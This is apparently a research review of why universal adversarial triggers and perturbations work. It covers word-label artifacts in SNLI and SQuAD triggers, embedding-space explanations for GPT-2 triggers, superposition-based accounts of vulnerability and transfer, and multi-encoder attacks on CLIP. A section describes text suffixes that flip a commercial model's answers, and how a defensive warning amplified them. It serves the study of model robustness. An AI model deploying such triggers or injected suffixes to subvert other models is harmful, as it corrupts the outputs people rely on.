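The same few tokens can change a model's answer on many different texts only if the model responds to them in much the same way each time. Researchers have offered two explanations for this consistency. One is that the model learned from its training data to associate certain words with certain labels, so an attacker only has to add one of those words. The other is that a trigger, although it reads as nonsense, has an internal representation close to that of the text the attacker wants the model to produce. The evidence for word associations is much stronger, but it covers only some tasks.

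### Words that go with a label

Paid workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI by reading a photo caption and writing one sentence for each label: entailment, neutral and contradiction. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is doing what it describes. A classifier can then learn to predict contradiction from the word "nobody", without comparing the two sentences. Researchers call such accidental patterns dataset artifacts.

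Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ].

The denominator is how often the word and the label would occur together if they were unrelated. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hypotheses for each of the three labels, and "nobody" appears in 30 of the 3,000: 27 contradictions, two neutral sentences and one entailment. For contradiction, the numerator is 27/3,000 = 0.009 and the denominator is 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0033. The ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. For entailment, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.3. A word that occurs equally often with every label has a PMI of zero.

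A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would have a ratio of 3 and outrank "nobody" because of a single sentence. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count, which changes the ratios in the example to about 1.15 for "nobody" and 1.01 for the rare word.

They ranked all the words in SNLI this way and looked up the ranks of ten trigger words for each target label. All ten triggers for contradiction were in the top 3%, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten for neutral were in the top 2%, though "adoptive" was only at the 27th percentile. The match was weaker for entailment, where five of the ten were in the top 5% and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile.

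This shows that the search tends to find such words, but not that the association is enough to make a trigger work. So Wallace and colleagues also skipped the search and chose words with a high PMI for contradiction. Adding "no" in front of the hypothesis cut the classifier DA's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 2.26%. Adding "tv" cut it to 1.45%, and "naked" to 3.77%. An attacker who just counts words in the training data therefore does almost as well as one who uses the gradient search.

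The last two words also help answer the objection that a negation can change the correct label. Putting "tv" in front of "a man is sleeping" negates nothing, although a reader might call the result neutral. Negation therefore can't be the whole reason for the fall in accuracy. Wallace and colleagues did not run a stricter test of the artifact explanation, which would be to retrain the classifier on data without these associations and see whether the triggers stop working.

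### Why few triggers lead to entailment

Attacks meant to change other labels to entailment mostly fail. Of the five words that Wallace and colleagues list for contradiction pairs, "impress" lowered DA's accuracy the most, from 84.8% to 63.8%. But the share of pairs that DA labelled neutral rose from 10.1% to 36.0%, and the share labelled entailment fell from 5.1% to 0.2%.

Wallace and colleagues suspect another bias is responsible. Classifiers tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise. An attacker who must choose one word for all pairs can't increase this overlap, because each premise has different words, and the added word will usually reduce it. If all three words of "a man sleeps" also occur in the premise, the overlap is 100%, and putting "impress" in front lowers it to 75%.

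They did not test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. A hypothesis follows from a premise only if every part of the hypothesis does. Adding a word to the hypothesis can easily introduce a detail that the premise doesn't support, but rarely removes one. Even a classifier with no bias towards overlap would therefore be hard to push towards entailment.

### Matching the type of answer

SQuAD has no fixed labels, so Wallace and colleagues instead computed the PMI between the type of question and the four words before and after each correct answer. "Because" ranked highest among the words before answers to "why" questions, and it is also in the "why" trigger. But the same trigger contains "how", which never occurs in that position in the data, and "known", which is at the first percentile. One "when" trigger has "bani" and "evergreen" after the planted date, and neither word ever follows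 a real answer to a "when" question.

They then built triggers directly from the ten highest-ranking words, trying 20 random combinations for each question type and keeping the best. The table compares the success rates on BiDAF of these triggers, the planted answer alone, and the triggers optimized on that model.

| Question type | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words | Optimized trigger |
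|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The high-PMI words helped noticeably only on "who" questions. The "why" version never succeeded, even though it contained "because". Part of the reason may be that PMI scores words one at a time and ignores their order. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the planted answer, the success rate of the "why" trigger fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. The success rate of the "where" trigger, which was computed on two models, fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

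In a more revealing experiment, the researchers cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and applied the triggers again. BiDAF returned the planted answer for 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions.

In the full question, the word "battle" can point the model to the sentence about the battle. Without that word, the model can only look for something that resembles a date, and it chose the planted date over every other date in the paragraph. This suggests that the triggers exploit a tendency to match answers to the type of question. Two other results are consistent with this. The optimized triggers repeat question words next to the answer, as in "who who who", and an attacker can swap the planted answer for another of the same type.

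A weakness of this experiment is that any date is an acceptable answer to "when?", so choosing the planted one is not really an error. Wallace and colleagues also did not report how often the model chooses the planted answer on shortened questions without the words around it, so it is unclear how much those words contribute.

### Word patterns in a current model

Liu and colleagues found similar artifacts in 2026 in Jev, the commercial model that answers developers' questions about a text, so the problem may not be limited to small classifiers trained on a single dataset. Many of their universal suffixes contain a fragment such as "question: is 'no' accurate". Jev might be following this as an instruction or reacting to the words themselves.

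Jev does not seem to be following the suffixes as instructions, since small changes to their wording removed most of their effect. In a fresh run on the same 264 documents, the original suffixes changed 46% of the answers. Deleting the word "question", which carries no instruction, reduced this to 4%, and replacing "no" with "yes" or "false" with "true" reduced it to 3%. Shuffling the tokens, or keeping only the label word, reduced it to zero.

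Liu and colleagues also added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev not to follow any instructions in the text. The suffixes then changed 155 answers, up from 122. The researchers attribute this to the warning's wording, which includes "question", "label" and "output". On encyclopedia entries, a suffix lacking the word "question" changed none of the 30 answers at first but all 30 once the warning was added, apparently because the warning supplied the missing part of the trigger.

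Liu and colleagues compare this behaviour to the shortcuts that earlier classifiers learned from their datasets. The resemblance is only partial, because a single word is enough in SNLI, while Jev responds to a particular sequence. Jev is also a closed commercial model, so they could not count how often these words appear with "no" in its training data, the way Wallace and colleagues did for SNLI.

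### The embedding-region hypothesis

Word counts are less helpful for explaining triggers for text generators, which have no labels and learn from enormous text collections. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed a geometric explanation in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* A language model represents texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors. They suggest that a trigger behaves like a single vector in the region that contains the text it was optimized to produce. The model would then continue the trigger as if it had read a meaningful sentence from that region.

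They tested this on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, using the trigger from Wallace and colleagues that makes it produce racist text. They compared ten groups of texts:

- the trigger and three variants with a different racial group as the last word
- the racist sentences used to compute the trigger
- other racist sentences
- seven groups of harmless sentences written by ChatGPT, including random sentences, positive statements about four groups of people, and sentences about climate change and Donald Trump.

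For each text, the researchers averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors for all the tokens into one vector of 768 numbers. They then used UMAP, a method that arranges points in fewer dimensions while trying to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. In three dimensions, the triggers formed a tight cluster with both groups of racist sentences, apart from the other groups. When they varied UMAP's settings and used up to 250 dimensions, the triggers were still closest on average to the racist sentences by four measures of distance.

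The pattern was weaker for two other triggers, one claiming that the Earth is flat and one opposing vaccination. Both were close to the sentences they were meant to produce, but also to sentences that argued the opposite. GPT-2's output was also mixed, and some of the text it generated from the anti-vaccination trigger supported vaccination. These triggers seem to capture a topic but not an opinion. Their wording may be enough to explain this, since the first contains "earth" and the second contains "Doctors", "vaccinated" and "Poison".

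### What closeness can show

Three triggers, one of them with three near copies, are a small sample. Subhash and colleagues also took their measurements after a UMAP projection, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances between clusters, even in 250 dimensions. They tried two other methods and chose UMAP because it gave the most useful picture, which makes a chance pattern more likely. They acknowledge that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture, but they don't report comparing the original 768-dimensional vectors directly, which would have avoided the problem.

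The average of the vectors is also a poor indicator of what the model is about to write. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the final-layer vector at the last position alone, but most of the average comes from final-layer vectors at earlier positions, which don't affect the continuation.

Even without these problems, closeness in the final layer would be weak evidence. The vectors there mainly determine which tokens are likely to come next, so texts that the model would continue in similar ways should have similar vectors. Wallace and colleagues selected the trigger because GPT-2 continues it with racist text, so its closeness to racist text may show only that the attack works.

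A better test would compare triggers that work with similar strings that do not. Subhash and colleagues had both kinds, because they had tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words and only six produced coherent racist text, but they left the 18 failures out of the comparison. If those failures lie just as close to the racist sentences, closeness cannot explain why the trigger works.

### Later tests

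The closest later test is in *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), which used a gradient-guided search to find 20-token nonsense prompts that each made a chat model output one chosen sentence. It compared these with random tokens and with ordinary prompts that asked the model to repeat the same sentence. This time the comparison used the final vector for the last token, which is the one the model uses. In a UMAP plot for LLaMA2-7B, the three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters.

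The plot suggests that nonsense prompts are not close to ordinary prompts containing the text they produce, as they would be if they stood in for that text. But the plot has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier one. It relies on UMAP, and the ordinary prompts all begin with the same request, which might be enough to group them together. The nonsense prompts were also optimized for single sentences and are not universal triggers.

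In the same study, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence on average. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appeared in those sentences. The search had apparently found words that go with that kind of text in the training data, much as "nobody" goes with contradiction. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the prompts. A prompt that only had to fall within a broad range of meanings should survive such a small change more often.

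Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, measured activity inside the network without a projection. They asked two OPT models, open text generators from Meta, for facts such as which continent a place is in. People wrote some of the prompts, and a gradient search found the others, which were five-token strings. Each prompt had to work for many places, so the machine-made ones resemble universal triggers with a useful purpose.

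When two prompts were of the same kind, the overlap in the units they activated correlated with how often they led to the same answer, at between 0.55 and 0.66. When one prompt was written by a person and the other by a machine, the correlation was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger. Nonsense and ordinary language can therefore lead to the same answer through largely different internal activity. This counts against the idea that a nonsense prompt works by imitating the representation of a natural one, at least in the middle of the network.

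Closeness in the input embeddings is also an unreliable guide. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) considers prompts made of free vectors that need not match any token. It proposes that such a prompt can perform a task nearly as well as the best one while its nearest tokens spell out any chosen text, even one that contradicts the task. A prompt in ordinary words doesn't have to be about its target either. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) steered recent models towards the first answer option, or towards even numbers, with fluent prompts that were semantically indistinguishable from random unrelated text.

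Some text that looks like nonsense carries meaning for a model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short texts that two models could turn back into the originals. Five other models answered questions about the garbled texts with 80% accuracy on average, compared with 98% for the originals and 54% when the original words were shuffled and mixed with special characters.

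Inside one model, the representations of a garbled text and its original grew closer as the model read the question, especially at words related to the text. Some of this is expected because both inputs end with the same question. The garbled texts also keep some of the original words, and the method worked much less well when the researchers excluded those words. The result therefore supports the idea that meaning plays a role, but much of that meaning may come from a few surviving keywords.

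In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) computed nonsense prompts of ten tokens that made a model produce a particular continuation. They then deleted and replaced individual tokens, and shuffled their order, to see when the continuation changed. Their main results are for Pythia-6.9B, and they found similar results for five other models.

Seventy-three percent of the prompts could be shortened without changing the output. Of the tokens that remained, some were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation. The order of the earlier tokens also mattered.

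Changing one keyword could change the matching part of the output. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in an otherwise unreadable prompt changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. This suggests that the prompt does not act as one indivisible vector. Natural prompts behaved similarly. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of a natural prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important.

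These prompts were not universal, since each had one fixed continuation and was not combined with other text. But the shuffling experiment by Subhash and colleagues suggests the same for a universal trigger. Five of the six orders that kept the trigger's original last word at the end still produced coherent racist text, compared with only one of the other 18.

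## Overlapping features as a cause of vulnerability and transfer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes adversarial examples to overlap between the directions a network uses to represent different properties of its input. These directions overlap because a network often represents more properties than it has dimensions. Because of this overlap, an attacker can disturb one property by slightly changing many others. In small networks built to test this idea, the best attack depends only on how the directions are arranged. Two networks with the same arrangement therefore have the same weaknesses, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

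### Storing more features than dimensions

A feature, in this theory, is a property of the input such as "contains a dog", and its activation a is a number for how strongly the property is present. A layer represents features linearly if each one has its own direction v and the layer's representation is approximately the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

To read feature j, a later layer takes the inner product of h with v_j. If every direction has length 1, this gives

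v_j · h = a_j + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (v_j · vᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the rest is interference from other features. Interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m dimensions can have only m perpendicular directions. If a network stores more features than this, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

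*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely present. In one experiment, a network learned to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

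Overlap causes little interference when features are rarely active together, because most terms in the interference sum are then zero. But this holds only for ordinary inputs, and an attacker can activate combinations of features that hardly ever occur naturally.

Many standard networks have too few dimensions for all their features to be perpendicular. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

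### The bottleneck network and its best attack

The features inside a trained network are usually unknown, so Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they are known. For each of L classes, the input contains one or more numbers between 0 and 1 that count as evidence for that class. Most of these numbers are zero, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence.

The network has two layers, both linear:

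h = Wₑx and z = W_d h.

The encoder Wₑ compresses the input x into a vector h of m numbers, where m is smaller than the number of classes. The decoder W_d turns h into logits. The logit of class c is w_c · h, where w_c is the row of W_d for that class. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

With this task, the researchers could recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. This rules out the problem Atanasova and colleagues found with text triggers, which is that a trigger can change the correct answer along with the network's.

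An attacker who wants class k instead of class j has to raise the difference between their logits, (w_k − w_j) · h. Adding δ to the input changes h by Wₑδ, so the difference rises by

(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

For a given length of δ, this inner product is largest when the two vectors are parallel. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The vector w_k − w_j is normal to the boundary between classes j and k in the bottleneck, and Wₑᵀ converts it into changes to the input. In the trained networks, the encoder stored evidence for each class i in roughly the direction wᵢ. The attacker therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_k − w_j), even if class i is neither the source nor the target.

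### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents the evidence for four classes, x₁ to x₄, in a two-dimensional bottleneck along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), like the two opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' network. The bottleneck then contains only x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, so the network cannot distinguish more evidence for class 3 from less evidence for class 1.

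To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker needs w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Its inner products with the four class vectors give

δ ∝ (−1, 1, 1, −1).

The attacker lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises it for class 2, as expected, but also raises it for class 3 and lowers it for class 4. The changes for classes 3 and 4 have the same effect on the logits as those for classes 1 and 2.

Adding δ = t · (−1, 1, 1, −1) to the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives class 1 a logit of 1 − 2t and class 2 a logit of 2t. The logits are equal at t = 0.25, where δ has length 0.5. Just past that point, the network outputs class 2, although the evidence still favours class 1 by about 0.75 to 0.25.

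If the network had four dimensions, one for each class, the best perturbation would be proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0). The network's answer would change only at a length of 0.71, where the evidence for classes 1 and 2 is 0.5 each. The correct answer is also tied at that length, so a longer perturbation would turn the input into a real example of class 2.

This calculation ignores the limits on input values: the evidence for class 4 falls to −0.25, but the task allows nothing below zero. An attacker can avoid this by using the direction (−1, 1, 1, 0), which leaves class 4 unchanged. The answer then changes at a length of 0.58, with the evidence at 0.67 to 0.33, so overlap still makes the attack easier.

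### One perturbation for every input in a class

The formula for δ contains the network's weights but not the input. In a linear network, the best perturbation for a pair of classes is therefore universal for that pair, although Stevinson and colleagues do not say so. The same direction works for every input, as it does with a straight boundary between two classes.

The table shows this for the four-class network, using the perturbation (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which has length 0.6. The lead is the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2.

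| Input | Lead before | Lead after | Evidence for classes 1 and 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 |

The lead falls by 1.2 for each input. The model now classifies the first three inputs as class 2, although class 1 is still correct. The fourth keeps its label because its lead was larger than 1.2. The third input stays within the allowed range of values, so it is a valid adversarial example even in the original task.

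A single perturbation that works on inputs from all the classes has to be longer than one for inputs from a single class. Suppose there are four inputs, each with evidence of 1 for its own class and none for the others. The shortest vector that brings the other three to the edge of class 2 is (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5), with length 0.71 instead of 0.5. Slightly beyond that length, the network misclassifies the inputs from classes 1 and 3, although their evidence still favours the original class over class 2 by about 1 to 0.5. With four separate dimensions, the attacker would need a length of 0.87, and the correct answers would change along with the network's. In this example, overlap makes a universal attack possible, and the attack pushes all the inputs towards one dominant label.

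In a deep network, the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels take the place of Wₑ, and they vary from image to image. A perturbation for a pair of classes would be universal only to the extent that these gradients are similar across images. Stevinson and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for every input and did not test universal perturbations.

### Attacks on the trained networks

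To test whether an attacker could find the predicted perturbation without knowing the formula, the researchers ran projected gradient descent on trained networks, with five random starting points for each size. The cosine similarity between the perturbations found and those predicted averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, the similarity was zero. Adding a ReLU to the decoder did not change the averages for the two larger sizes.

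The close match is not very surprising, because the gradient of the loss in a linear network is always a weighted sum of vectors of the form Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), and an attack that follows gradients could hardly find anything very different. The formula also holds for linear networks without overlapping features. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, it does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

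Experiments that vary the amount of overlap give better evidence. When the researchers made the bottleneck as wide as the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also varied the number of classes at two fixed widths, and the table shows the accuracy under attack with a perturbation limit of 0.2.

| Width of the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
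|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot explain most of the decline in accuracy. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%. Adding classes could still lower accuracy without any overlap, because it gives the network more wrong classes to choose from.

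In another test, the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

Shi and colleagues note that the evidence from the wide bottleneck has a gap, because removing the overlap also changed the width relative to the number of classes. Storing more classes than dimensions always produces overlap, so no perfect control exists, but reducing the overlap at a fixed width would come closer.

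### When a perturbation transfers

Suppose a second network stores the same features but rotates or reflects the whole arrangement by a matrix Q. Its encoder is QWₑ and its class vectors are Qw_c, so its best attack is

(QWₑ)ᵀ Q(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Both networks have exactly the same weakness, although their weights look different. Only the angles between the features matter.

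The angles can differ in the four-class network. Its classes form two opposite pairs, which can be arranged in three ways, apart from rotations and reflections, depending on which class is opposite class 1. The next table shows the effect of applying the perturbation computed for the first arrangement, t · (−1, 1, 1, −1), to the input (1, 0, 0, 0) in all three.

| Class opposite class 1 | Logit of class 1 | Highest other logit | Label once t exceeds 0.25 |
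|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 (original network) | 1 − 2t | 2t, class 2 | Class 2 |
| Class 2 | 1 − 2t | 2t, class 3 | Class 3 |
| Class 4 | 1 | 0, classes 2 and 3 | Class 1 |

The second network makes a mistake, but not the one the attacker wanted. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" perturbations changed many labels on other ImageNet networks, but rarely to "sea lion". On the third network, the four changes cancel out, so the attack fails at any strength.

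The arrangement a network learns depends on its training data. Classes that often occur together would frequently interfere if they were opposite each other, so training tends to place them at right angles. If the four classes form a ring in which neighbours often occur together, the only arrangement that keeps neighbours at right angles puts class 1 opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4. Without correlations, training could produce any of the three arrangements.

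Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three kinds of data and comparing all 45 pairs within each kind. In the first, all the evidence was independent. In the second, each class tended to occur with one partner. In the third, the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together. The similarity column shows how strongly the cosines between classes in one network correlate with those in another, for six classes in two dimensions.

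| Training data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Partners | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer between networks with the same design and task rises from almost none to almost complete as the arrangements converge. Only the correlations in the data varied, so this result is more controlled than the 2017 transfer table. However, the three kinds of data also produce different inputs, some of which may be easier to attack. Comparing more and less similar pairs of networks trained on one kind of data would avoid this problem.

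Correlated features sometimes overlap, and the interference between them can help a network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and recover lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Networks with a narrow bottleneck or a penalty on large weights gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, so "December" helped them recover "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order.

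### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a bottleneck just before the final layer of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. The formula for δ no longer applies directly because many non-linear layers lie between the pixels and the bottleneck, so the researchers compared two sets of numbers instead.

For each class c, the first set gives the perturbation's expected effect on that class's logit, estimated from the slope of the logit at the original image. The second set uses only the weights of the final layer. For an attack from class s to class t, it gives w_c · (w_t − w_s), the overlap between class c and the direction of the attack. The researchers left out the source and target classes because the attack affects those by design.

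In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives the average correlation between the two sets for different bottleneck widths.

| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
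| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The narrower the bottleneck, the better the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack. This is partly a direct result of the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest bottleneck has two dimensions, so two numbers determine all ten logits. Any attack that moves those numbers roughly from one class towards another will affect the other eight classes in the predicted pattern.

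The effect also appeared without an added bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made CIFAR-10 transformers use fewer of their 384 dimensions. The number needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations concern the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. On CIFAR-10, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in line with accuracy on clean images. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The small gain under attack also means that overlap between classes in the last layer cannot be the main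 reason these networks are vulnerable, though overlapping features in earlier layers might be.

The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They expect attackers to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and superposition may be that weakness mainly in networks with little spare capacity.

The explanation for transfer has a similar limit. Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with different random starting weights arranged their classes in much the same way, with "cat" near "dog". But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs, accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were evenly spaced, and their order differed from run to run. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflected which classes the networks confused, and that it disappeared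 along with the confusion. A shared arrangement in the last layer therefore could not explain transfer between such accurate networks.

### Does robust training reduce overlap?

If overlap causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Networks with more features per dimension were also more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs.

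Gorton and Lewis could not directly count the features in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and rebuild each representation from a few of them. The representations of adversarially trained networks were easier to rebuild, which they interpret as less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more directions than clean ones, an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last group of layers. Gorton and Lewis consider it possible that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, a stronger claim than Stevinson and colleagues make. But they could not change the overlap between features in ResNet-18 itself, and adversarial training may make representations easier to rebuild for reasons other than less superposition.

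Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this result to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave 30 of the 100 features large values and the other 70 values small enough for a perturbation to overwhelm easily. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, at every level of sparsity he tried. Storing fewer features reduced the overlap between them. The two explanations are therefore compatible, at least in this simple setting, where "non-robust" only means that a feature has small values.

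In larger networks, greater robustness does not always come with less overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread across a sparse autoencoder's directions. Adversarial training cut this number by up to 60% in small networks that distinguished ten classes, but could double it in those that distinguished only two. After adversarial training, the later layers of a wide ResNet-18 represented up to four times as many features. A network with spare capacity can apparently become more robust while storing more features, which contradicts the simple prediction. Both this measure and Gorton and Lewis's depend on how well the autoencoder finds the network's real features, so neither is conclusive.

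### Compressed networks and universal perturbations

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing universality directly. It studies networks whose weights are concentrated in a few neurons or a few directions, which makes the networks easy to compress. If a layer multiplies changes in one direction by 10 and in all others by 1, an attacker gains most from that direction, whatever the image. Larger weights alone amplify every direction without singling one out.

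Barsbey and colleagues therefore predicted that concentrating a network's weights would make it vulnerable to universal perturbations, but that increasing their size would not. They trained two series of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. In one, they concentrated the weights in fewer neurons while keeping their overall size fixed, and in the other they increased the overall size without concentrating them. Both changes made the networks more vulnerable to input-specific attacks, but only concentration made them more vulnerable to universal ones. They got similar results with a ResNet-18, and also found that training against universal perturbations made the dominant weights more equal in size.

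Concentrating a network's weights in fewer directions leaves less room to keep features apart, so it may well increase superposition. But Barsbey and colleagues did not measure how much features overlap. Strong amplification of a few directions might be enough to explain their result, just as it was enough to explain the perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from the singular vectors of hidden layers.

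## Transfer between models and the similarity of their representations

Attacks transferred almost completely between the small bottleneck networks once training had led them to arrange their features similarly. Nobody knows the features of a large model in advance, so researchers studying current models estimate how similar two models' representations are and check whether attacks transfer between them. One image perturbation can disrupt many encoders that the attacker never used, but standard similarity scores predict transfer only within some groups of models. A mathematical reason to expect a weak link between similarity and transfer is that two networks can compute exactly the same function, and therefore share every adversarial input, through different representations.

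### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single perturbation that would work across datasets, tasks and models. They mainly targeted CLIP image encoders, which can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the class name whose embedding is nearest to the photograph's.

The attack needs no labels. It minimizes the similarity between an encoder's embeddings of the original and perturbed images, averaged over ImageNet photographs. No pixel changes by more than 12 on a scale of 0 to 255, a slightly looser limit than the 10 used in the 2017 experiment.

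To avoid depending on the details of one encoder, Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over several. Running dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so they kept a pool of 16, 32 or 64 and used only a quarter of it at a time, choosing the encoders with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ).

Rᵢ is a running average of encoder i's loss, which stays high while the perturbation fails to fool that encoder. The second term favours encoders that the attacker has rarely chosen. Here nᵢ is the number of times the attacker has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. After 100 choices, this term adds 0.43 for an encoder chosen 50 times and 1.36 for one chosen five times.

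They measured success as the share of performance lost, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives averages over nine encoders that were not in any pool. In each row, the second column gives the best result among six earlier methods.

| Test | Earlier methods | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet | 40.4% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
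| Traffic signs | 73.5% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Car models | 39.2% | 26.3% | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| Average of eight datasets | 51.6% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| Finding an image's caption | 43.8% | 42.3% | 63.7% | 71.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the variety of encoders. With the pool of 16, choosing encoders at random gave an average of 66.9%, only 2.3 percentage points lower than choosing them with the formula.

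The perturbations also disrupted four models that combine an image encoder with a language model to write captions or answer questions. With the largest pool, the loss of performance on COCO photographs ranged from 28.6% for MiniGPT-4 to 64.1% for BLIP2. On one set of questions, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4%. All four models use CLIP-type encoders, so the transfer may happen entirely inside the encoder, with the language model describing whatever embedding it receives.

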